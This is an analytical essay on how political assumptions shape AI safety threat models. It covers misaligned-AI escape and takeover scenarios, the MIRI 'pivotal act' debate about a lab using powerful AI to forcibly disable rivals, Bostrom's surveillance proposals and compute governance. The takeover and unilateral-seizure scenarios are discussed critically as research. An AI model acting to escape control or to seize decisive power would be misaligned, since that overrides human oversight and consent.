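# How AI safety researchers' political assumptions shape which threat models they prioritize

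## Threat models and the political assumptions inside them

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People disagree about its scope. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that many definitions put catastrophic or existential harm first, but argues against drawing any sharp line between those harms and lesser ones. Most of the researchers discussed here do put catastrophe first. Some work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. Others work on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, treaties and company rules that might keep the technology safe. Many in both groups came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good, or from the overlapping rationalist community, which grew up around the online forum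 LessWrong and was worrying about AI well before most academics were. The field is small, with the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, a little over half of them on technical problems.

AI safety researchers are too few to study every danger, and they use threat models to make much of the choice. A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by what steps, and what would fail to stop it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) traces the practice to cybersecurity and national security. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, mainly considers people who might use an AI model to do damage. Alignment researchers stretched the term to cover the AI system itself as the source of the danger. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development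 model, which explains how powerful AI gets built, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. DeepMind's safety team compiled its *Threat Model Literature Review* for the stated purpose of guiding its research priorities, and judged each threat model by how well it would help the team think up alignment projects and choose between them.

Threat models rely on political assumptions when they require institutions to fail. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes a well-known argument in four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those develop goals that conflict with human ones, some of these seek power to reach their goals, and humanity ends up disempowered. The first three steps are mostly about the machines, but the fourth also depends on everybody else, because it happens only if governments,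 companies and armies fail to notice the danger or fail to act on it.

In another example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a scenario from hazard to event to consequence. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, which far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking. It makes bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. The main safeguard, which comes early in the chain, is to halt development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research. But this format has no place for who orders the halt, by what right, or what the developer's rivals do in the meantime. Anyone who relies on the halt has to fill these gaps with political assumptions, meaning stated or unstated premises about how states, publics, companies or rivals will behave, or about who is entitled to act.

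### States, legitimacy and collective action

A state is the obvious candidate to order a halt. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its means rather than its ends, as whatever body successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory. That definition tells us who may send inspectors to a data centre, but not whether the inspectors would understand what they found. That depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides, for example to inspect, tax or enforce. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons to expect governments to struggle: regulators would need a detailed grasp of the technology, companies can generally move to another country, and slow rules may not cope with systems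 that act much faster than people do. A researcher can accept that a state has the right to halt a training run and still assume that it would do so badly.

Weber's definition also contains the word "legitimate", which has a sociological sense and a moral one. Weber used the sociological sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a regime is legitimate in this sense when the people living under it believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in the law. In the moral sense, a regime is legitimate only if its power is justified, so a popular usurper may well be illegitimate.

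Philosophers ground moral legitimacy in different things. John Locke grounded it in consent, arguing that nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it. Proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes a decision legitimate, even if the decision is poor. Others look to results. Jeremy Bentham asked whether a law adds to citizens' happiness, and Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves.

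Suppose a company could end the danger from everyone else's AI by some drastic act that nobody had voted for. Someone who cares only about results might say that it should go ahead. Someone who cares about consent or procedure will say that it has no right to, however well it turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar question, which Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter raised with climate change and pandemics in mind. They asked whether an undemocratic decision can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to deal with the threat. Peter doubts that superior knowledge can often make such a decision legitimate, since knowledge seldom settles what a political decision should be. The condition about evidence looks especially hard to meet for AI, because experts disagree about both the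 size of the threat and the remedy.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it as a group, contrary to the usual assumption at the time. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so he has little reason to pay. The incentive to contribute also shrinks as the group grows, since each member captures a tenth of the benefit of his own effort in a group of ten identical members but only a millionth in a group of a million. Olson therefore predicted that large groups need coercion or "selective incentives" (rewards and penalties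 that depend on whether the individual contributed), while small groups can sometimes negotiate a deal. Elinor Ostrom's later work on shared resources qualified this prediction.

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and billions of people bear the risk. By Olson's logic, the companies could agree among themselves, whether to slow down or to lobby against rules, far more easily than the public could organise to restrain them.

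They might still fail to agree on caution. Askell and colleagues model two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners to get ahead. The table below illustrates this model with invented payoffs, listing Firm A's first in each cell.

| | Firm B takes care | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs follow the order in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A player does best by cheating alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both cheat, and worst by cooperating alone. Cheating here means rushing, and A gets more by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 1 when they could have had 3.

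With these payoffs, A does better by rushing however much it trusts B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. Taking care is then worth 3*p* to A, and rushing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is larger for every possible *p*. Suppose that courts, regulators or customers cut the reward for rushing alone from 5 to 2. Rushing is then worth *p* + 1, and taking care is better whenever *p* is above one half. Cooperation is now possible if someone can actually change the payoff and each firm thinks the other is more likely than not to take care. Neither condition is a claim about AI. The first is usually a claim about state capacity and the second a claim about trust.

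Askell and colleagues caution that modeling the situation as a game played once makes it look bleaker than it is, because firms that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating. They also caution that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, without which firms have much less reason to race.

### Ordinary democratic failure

A threat model may also need an account of how democracies fail, which usually happens less dramatically than in a military coup. "Ordinary democratic failure" here means failure through executive aggrandizement, manipulated elections, capture by special interests, unenforced laws, or voters who tolerate abuses.

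Executive aggrandizement happens when an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, mostly by legal means. Bermeo (2016) uses Turkey as an example in *On Democratic Backsliding*. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Leaders who weaken checks in this way often manipulate elections too, typically long before polling day. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. His party, which was also popular, took 73% of the seats in 2013, while its strongest competitor got less than 9%. Bermeo observes that such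 gradual changes seldom set off mass resistance. This counts against any threat model in which people rally once the danger becomes obvious.

The threat of capture by interests follows fairly directly from the example of the farmers and their tariff. US farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurers pay. Consumers, who pay the higher prices, have no similar way to recruit members, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for them.

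Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety programme, is a voluntary code, but it has the same weakness as a law without enforcement. Askell and colleagues report that it has a poorer reputation than the equivalent body in nuclear power, perhaps because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

In 2017 Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in a special election for Montana's seat in the US House, assaulted a reporter the day before the vote and still won. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, studied that election alongside an experiment in which people chose between candidates, some of whom took undemocratic positions. They found that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first, and that the fraction shrank as partisanship grew stronger.

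### Five questions to put to an argument

Most arguments about AI catastrophe leave at least some of their politics unstated. Five questions bring it out.

1. Who acts? It could be a company, a government, an alliance of states, the public, or an AI system working for one of them.
2. What is the state assumed to be able to do? Passing a law is one thing, and finding a hidden data centre is another.
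3. Whose consent does the action need, and would a fair procedure or a good result do instead?
4. Why should cooperation fail, or succeed? The answer should mention the number of parties, what each gains by cheating and how far they trust one another.
5. What happens if the actor is bad, or turns bad later, or hands over to someone who is?

The proposal to halt development before AI research becomes automated rests on several political assumptions. Presumably a government would enforce the halt, and it must be able to see inside the companies and tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Its own voters may have consented through an election, but foreigners who face the same risk have not. Rival governments must either join in or be too far behind to matter. If the government is bad, the halt gives it the power to stop every dangerous project except its own. None of this refutes the proposal,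 but someone who is hopeful about these issues will rank the dangers differently from someone who isn't.

### The same technical beliefs, a different ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Ada and Ben both assign a 10% chance to a dangerous AI system escaping its developers' control, and a 10% chance to political leaders using AI to try to seize power. To get the risk of a catastrophe, each multiplies the chance of the event by the chance that institutions fail to stop it.

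| | Escapes stopped | Risk from escape | Seizures stopped | Risk from seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 10% × 0.80 = 8% | 95% | 10% × 0.05 = 0.5% |
| Ben | 60% | 10% × 0.40 = 4% | 50% | 10% × 0.50 = 5% |

Ada and Ben have identical technical beliefs but trust different institutions. Ada trusts courts, elections and soldiers' oaths to defeat a coup but doubts anyone could catch a runaway AI, so she considers escape sixteen times as great a risk as a coup. Ben thinks engineers and governments would contain most escapes but gives constitutional checks only about an even chance of stopping a coup, so he worries slightly more about leaders seizing power.

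The reversal in ranking is less robust than it looks. If Ben raised his estimate of an escape from 10% to anything above 12.5%, he would rank escape first too. Ada would have to lower hers below 0.625% before she ranked seizures first. Political assumptions decide the order when the other estimates are close, but large differences in those estimates can easily outweigh them. The example also treats the two kinds of belief as separate, although the 10% chance of an escape depends partly on how recklessly companies race, which is a political matter. And the next researcher might do more good on a smaller risk that nobody is working on than on the larger one.

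### The rival explanation

The example shows that political assumptions could drive priorities, but they may not. Researchers may start from technical beliefs, focus on the danger those beliefs make most frightening, and later adopt political views that fit. Someone convinced that superintelligence will be uncontrollable has a reason to want drastic intervention, and so to think well of whoever might carry it out, while someone who sees AI as an obedient tool will naturally ask who controls it.

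*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that they divided over what AI is, with some treating it as an uncontrollable agent and others as a controllable tool. These outlooks correlated strongly with how fast respondents wanted development to go. Experts who knew little about AI safety concepts also tended to rate catastrophe as less likely. These are correlations, so they don't show which belief came first.

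In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's interview podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, each pair from different speakers, and found contradictory conclusions in 82% of them. The disagreements came mostly from forecasts and causal claims. Values played a much smaller part than they did in the debate over AI companionship.

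That counts against the idea that researchers just want different things. It is weaker evidence against the role of political assumptions, because a causal claim can be about society. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, one of the optimists, expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to gain a lasting decisive advantage, and he expects countermeasures to follow new dangers as they always have. In the scheme of Koçak and colleagues, the first is a causal premise and the second a factual one, but both are also assumptions about how companies and societies behave. The models had to infer about a third of the causal premises in the whole collection, because the speakers never stated them. The study covers only the reasoning people express, so it could not detect political views fitted to that reasoning afterwards.

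If political assumptions shape priorities, researchers who assign the same odds to AI systems going wrong should still rank the dangers differently, depending on how far they trust governments and companies. If technical beliefs shape priorities instead, those odds should predict the ranking, and knowing a researcher's politics should add little to the prediction. A correlation between politics and priorities would not by itself show which explanation is right, because it would also appear if researchers chose their politics to fit their fears.

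## Arguments for one decisive act by a small group

Someone who expects institutions to fail almost completely may conclude that a small group should act in their place. The best-known version of this idea in AI safety is the pivotal act, a single large action, usually by the first group with powerful AI, that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, and mostly from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The original definition was broader, covering any action that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* links the term's rapid spread to conversations that MIRI released in 2021 and suggests that most people picked up its meaning from context.

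### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, will kill everyone. A few of these reasons make up the case for a pivotal act.

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI above some level of ability would kill everyone, so its builders cannot learn from a failed first try. | Technical |
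| Soon after one group can build such an AI, several others can too. | Both |
| At least one of them would build it carelessly. | Political |
| Nobody can stop them by ordinary human means. | Political |
| A weak and therefore safe AI could not stop them either. | Both |
| The first group can get a powerful AI to do one very large task without killing everyone. | Technical |
| The group may use force on the others without their consent. | Political |

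Yudkowsky thinks the leading developer will have very little time to act. Two years after it can destroy the world, he writes, five others will be able to. In a September 2021 online debate about alignment with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, Yudkowsky guessed that even in the best case, the period when only a few groups had AGI would last between three months and two years. The technology spreads partly for technical reasons, since algorithms improve and the chips are already everywhere, but its spread also depends on whether governments let companies sell the chips and publish the algorithms. Yudkowsky accepts that a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would remove the time limit, but in 2022 he didn't treat such a halt as a realistic option.

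The political case for one decisive act depends mostly on the claim that ordinary human means will fail, which has little support. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if some measure short of superintelligence would be enough, people could take it now, and that he knew of none. He treats people's options as fixed. A treaty that no government would consider in 2021 might become possible after a frightening accident or a convincing demonstration of what AI systems can do.

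He is just as dismissive of weak AI. He expects that a language model posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He is probably right about Facebook, but he also assumes that a better-informed public would not get its government to restrain the company. The difficulty of alignment has no bearing on that assumption.

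Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is to burn all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required, because every sufficient act he knows of is outside the "Overton window", the range of policies people will seriously discuss, and he expects them all to stay there. So he more or less concedes that the public would not agree in advance. Burning the chips once would not be enough, since factories could make more. Somebody would have to keep monitoring the factories, which would turn the single act into a form of government.

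Yudkowsky is still pessimistic about pivotal acts. Most of *AGI Ruin* argues that the first group will probably fail to align its AI and will kill everyone by mistake. He sets a low standard for success, and would accept an AGI that carried out the pivotal act with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Who gave them the right?

Nate Soares, then running MIRI, often heard the objection that a small part of humanity should not have so much control over the future, and he agreed with much of it. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he writes that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would be the ideal way to handle the arrival of AGI. He supports more modest efforts at coordination, but he doesn't think a single global project is attainable, and he has a low opinion of what committees produce. He concludes that the duty to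 prevent catastrophe falls on "whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

Soares then argues that the group should end the immediate danger and do nothing more, because a society that permanently fixed its present values would commit a terrible wrong. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so two thousand years ago. He says the group should leave the larger questions to a process that allows moral growth, and make no lasting decisions until the emergency is over.

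In the terms philosophers of legitimacy use, Soares justifies the act by its result and everything after it by a fair procedure. People who did not consent to the act have only the group's word that the procedure will follow, so his argument depends heavily on whether they should trust the group. He argues that they should because alignment researchers have long thought about how to hand over the decision and generally take egalitarianism, moral humility and a lack of nationalism for granted. He adds that anyone able to align a superintelligence must be very competent and sane, which he believes goes along with a willingness to give up power.

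The evidence about shared values describes alignment researchers, but whoever wins the race will be in a position to carry out the decisive act. That could be a company with investors and a chief executive, or a government that has taken the company over. Even if the researchers are as egalitarian as Soares believes, they may not be the ones giving the orders.

The argument from competence has a different weakness. Four months earlier, Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that the field was not "remotely productive" on its lethal problems and could not recognise real progress if it happened. Soares could answer that a group which succeeded would be exceptional by definition, but then we can learn little about it from observing today's researchers. He would need other evidence that technical skill goes with restraint, and he offers no cases. Plenty of able people have held on to power, and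 those who seize it for good reasons may find it especially hard to decide that the emergency has ended.

Shared values could make matters worse, since colleagues who agree about most things are less likely to notice a mistake they all make. Critics also doubted that there is a neutral procedure to hand over to. Someone has to choose whose views count and how to combine them, and that choice will reflect the chooser's own values. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI who helped edit the essay, replied that the aim was always a future that does not favour the operators' values over everyone else's, not one free of human values. That is a reasonable aim, but outsiders would still need a way to check that the operators were keeping to it.

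A commenter on Soares's essay questioned the premise that states cannot cooperate in time. Bensinger replied that most hopes for governance seemed to need something like fifty years of warnings, mistakes and corrections, and that the world might have between one and five. The commenter thought fifty years was too pessimistic and cited examples from arms control. The ideas behind nuclear deterrence took shape around 1960 and led to an agreement in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed it in 1972. New START, a later nuclear treaty, took about two years.

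The dates show that major powers can sign an agreement within five years, but not that the agreement will hold. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. New START worked better, but its negotiators could draw on decades of experience with inspections.

### Critch's two replies

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them probably will. But he rejects the conclusion that advocates of pivotal acts draw from this. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously thought the first laboratory with safe AGI should forcibly shut down the others by hacking them, destroying their hardware, campaigning against them or threatening them. He adds that the leading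 laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to share this view.

Critch argues that planning such an act does damage long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with it. As the laboratory grows, its staff will suspect newcomers who don't share the mission, and once the laboratory has a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Rivals who hear of the plan, perhaps from departing employees, will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder. In a later post, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and act on their own idea of the greater good.

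These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch has no example of a laboratory that tried it. They are still plausible, and they count against Soares's case for trust, because a project that needs recruits willing to break other people's boundaries may not attract morally humble people.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware that is running an out-of-control AI, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AGI companies building and controlling these tools. He thinks a company could instead show its surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then have reason to help regulate the technology.

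*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) develops this alternative. Critch imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and what Critch would call a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part. He considers the process safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because nobody looks as if they are about to take over, but he does not claim that it will succeed.

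Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any sufficient measure is, and that a vague plan only sounds gentler. He also challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous) banned first, since that should be far easier.

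Yudkowsky is right that the immune system needs an enforcer, and Critch had not said who it would be. But a single laboratory that destroyed the world's chips would need the same surveillance and face even fewer outside checks, so Yudkowsky's questions are an objection to both plans, and a stronger one to his own.

Bensinger's longer answer was that a "safer" plan may be one that is less likely to cause harm itself or one that is less likely to be followed by harm. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the potential harm from faulty tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. Similarly, he argued, extra partners and procedures could slow the most careful AGI project until a careless one overtook it. He was willing to see people study pivotal processes, but he gave only about a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, they will be how it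 happens. He mainly wanted Critch to stop stigmatizing pivotal acts, which humanity might need.

A critic in the same discussion gave pivotal acts about the same 2–5% chance of being the solution. He complained that the concept leads people to favour sudden, heroic interventions over dull ones, such as a programme with a good chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. His objection gets some support from other complex systems, such as nuclear power stations, which engineers keep safe mostly with layers of protection that stop one failure from spreading, and which seldom need a heroic rescue. Bensinger replied that AGI is an invention, which will start working at some particular time, and that people cannot use a general rule about complex systems to recognise an exception to it.

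The critic also noticed that people at MIRI expected abrupt changes both in what AI could do and in how humanity might be saved, and he suspected that the same intuition lay behind both expectations. Bensinger said that the need for a pivotal act simply follows from AGI being sudden and powerful. The exchange raises the question of whether technical or political beliefs come first, and Bensinger's reply only partly answers it. If AGI is sudden, somebody has to act quickly, but whether that should be a laboratory, a government or an alliance depends on one's views of those institutions.

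Several readers of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* also traced the disagreement to assumptions about politics. One said the biggest crux was whether anyone could persuade the UN or other global institutions to care. Another suspected that some of the field's founders had dismissed regulation because of their libertarian background, though he gave no evidence. A third proposed that technical ability and political power can substitute for each other, so a group with unlimited amounts of either wouldn't need the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. On that view, someone who gives up on politics has to rely far more on the AI, as *AGI Ruin* more or less does.

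### When a plan to stop rivals makes them race

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate Critch's claim about racing. Companies A and B are both trying to build AGI, and each can take care or rush. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. Rushing adds 20 percentage points to a company's chance, whatever the other does. Winning is worth 10, and coming second is worth 6 because the loser still has products to sell. Rushing subtracts 1 from a company's payoff, to account for the money spent and the risk of an accident.

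B should rush if *d* × (*W* − *L*) is greater than *c*, where *d* is how much rushing raises B's chance of winning, *W* and *L* are the values of winning and losing, and *c* is the value B gives up by rushing. If B expects no pivotal act, the left side is 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8. That is less than *c*, which is 1, so B takes care. Once B learns that A will shut it down if A wins, losing is worth nothing to B, the left side rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2, and B rushes. The table gives B's expected payoff when A takes care.

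| A's plan | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 8 | 7.8 |
| Shut B down if A wins | 5 | 6 |
| Shut B down if A wins, but only if B rushed | 8 | 6 |

With these numbers, B rushes if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that A will carry out the shutdown. A may also speed up, since people who think winning would let them save the world will value winning more. If A values winning at 12 instead of 10, it rushes too. If B responds with its own shutdown plan, both companies rush and each expects a payoff of 4 instead of the 8 it could have had.

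In other conditions, the plan does not change B's speed. If the winner would have taken the whole market anyway, B was already rushing. If B is so far behind that rushing adds only 5 percentage points to its chance of winning, rushing is not worthwhile. B also holds back if it fears an accident enough to put the downside of rushing at 3, although a government that saw defeat as a disaster, worth −10, would rush even then.

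B also has no new reason to hurry if it trusts A to give it a fair share afterwards, because losing is then still worth 6. Soares's promise to hand over the future could therefore slow the race, but only if rivals believe it. A can also avoid giving B a new reason to hurry by threatening only reckless developers, as the bottom row of the table shows. That threat rewards B for taking care, provided that A can see how B is behaving and B knows it, but it is closer to a regulator's threat than to a pivotal act.

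One reader objected to Critch that a company with an aligned AGI would ask the AGI what to do, so the company's earlier intentions would hardly matter. But those intentions matter to B, which has to choose its speed before anyone can ask the AGI. Still, the model shows only how a plan could contribute to a race, not how large the effect would be among real companies, which already have commercial reasons to hurry.

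### Older arguments for emergency power

Political thinkers have long argued about whether someone may set aside the normal rules to save the state. In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, to deal with a particular crisis. The dictator served for six months at most. In Livy's history, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that the office did Rome no harm as long as dictators took office lawfully, served for a limited time and could not abolish the other institutions.

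Those limits eventually failed. Sulla marched his army on Rome and in 82 BC became dictator with no fixed term. He stepped down, but a generation later Julius Caesar took the office for life.

A pivotal act has none of the Roman safeguards. The group appoints itself and decides when the emergency is over, and its AI would be stronger than any institution that might object. Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist who defended emergency government in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), insisted that the people who will hold emergency power must never be the ones who decide to invoke it. Soares's argument breaks this rule from the start. A defender would say that nobody else will decide in time, but a legislature could settle in advance who may shut down a runaway AI and on what evidence. That would fit Critch's wish to take the job of shutting it down away from AGI companies.

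The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no law could contain a real emergency. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, when normal law stops applying. By that definition, a laboratory that carries out a pivotal act is claiming sovereignty over the world. Germany's constitution at the time let the president rule by emergency decree and let parliament cancel the decrees. When parliament did so in 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them. In February 1933, after a fire in the parliament building, he signed a decree suspending civil liberties, which stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

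Despite his emphasis on consent, John Locke gives Soares more support. He allowed rulers to act without the law, and sometimes against it, for the public good, and left the people to judge afterwards whether the rulers had done so. But in Locke's account the people could rebel if they judged that their rulers had abused this power, and they probably couldn't rebel against a group that can destroy every advanced chip on Earth.

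### Elected leaders and the turn to a ban

In the case for a pivotal act, the danger comes from careless developers. Governments appear mainly as too slow or too foolish to stop them, and the case leaves out elected leaders who weaken courts and legislatures. This is partly because democratic backsliding usually takes years, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between three months and two years. But a government can move faster. Turkey's removed thousands of judges in only six months. A leader who had already disabled the courts could take over the first group to build AGI and would then have the power to stop every rival.

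Like Soares, *How to make the future better* favors keeping humanity's options open, but the first of its three approaches to preventing the dominance of autocracy is to stop democracies from turning autocratic. Soares also opposed letting any government lock in its values, though he did not explain how an ordinary government might come to want to.

The leading advocates of this argument soon changed their minds about who should act. In the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down large AI training runs everywhere, track the chips, and enforce the ban by military force if necessary. By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research because it had grown more pessimistic that alignment work would succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international ban in a 2025 book, and MIRI has since worked on treaty proposals.

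Their main threat model, misaligned takeover, stayed the same while they went from doubting that governments could do anything useful to asking governments for one of the most demanding agreements in history. This suggests that, for them at least, their politics followed from their fear of takeover. The ban was not entirely new to them, since *AGI Ruin* had already named a worldwide halt as the one thing that would lift the time limit. But it now required states that could find hidden data centres and be trusted with the power to close them.

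## Arguments that rely on a strong and trustworthy state

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most general argument for giving states that kind of power. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. The urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, without plutonium or enriched uranium. Governments could not have kept the method secret for ever, because ordinary physics students would eventually have worked it out, and somebody would have used such a bomb.

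Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological progress continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many acting from self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident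 that it is false.

Bostrom reaches his remedies mostly by elimination. Censorship only buys time, since others will rediscover a dangerous idea. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, and if each of them could destroy a city, eight cities would be destroyed even if police stopped 99.9% of them. He concludes that states would need to watch everyone closely enough to catch the preparations. He imagines a compulsory neck-worn device with cameras and microphones, with AI systems checking the recordings in real time.

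Bostrom wants global governance strong enough to bind the great powers, for cases where states themselves are the danger and policing would not help. A new weapon might reward whoever strikes first, or a leading developer of superintelligence might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless.

He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a system that states build in advance and keep on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs, and letting each official see only what the job requires. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. But he discusses the downsides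 only briefly and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

The careful system would still outlast the people who built it, and a later government could remove Bostrom's independent parties, much as Turkey's government removed many of its judges. His argument also doesn't require a legitimate state. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower imposing a solution on everybody else would theoretically be enough. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

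### Watching chips instead of people

Universal surveillance makes sense only against weapons that anyone can make at home. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so a state might be able to control that training by watching a few hundred buildings. Compute governance builds on this idea by regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that AI also depends on data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those once they are public, whereas chips are physical objects with four useful properties.

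- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, although a determined state could hide one underground or inside another industrial site.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict a method of encryption called RSA.
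- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Measuring the talent of a research team is much harder.
- **Made by few firms.** Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Chips are detectable and quantifiable, so a government can use them to find out who is developing what. It could require cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international register of chips. Because chips are also excludable, a government can control who gets them. It can subsidise them for medical research, deny them to a hostile state, or cut off a developer who breaks safety rules. Chips could even be designed to limit how many others they connect to, or to block a very large job until several parties agree. With so few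 manufacturers, a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies to do most of this.

Suppose a law requires permission for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Biden used that figure as a reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so take an effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40% of the peak. For a developer with 10,000 chips:

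10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

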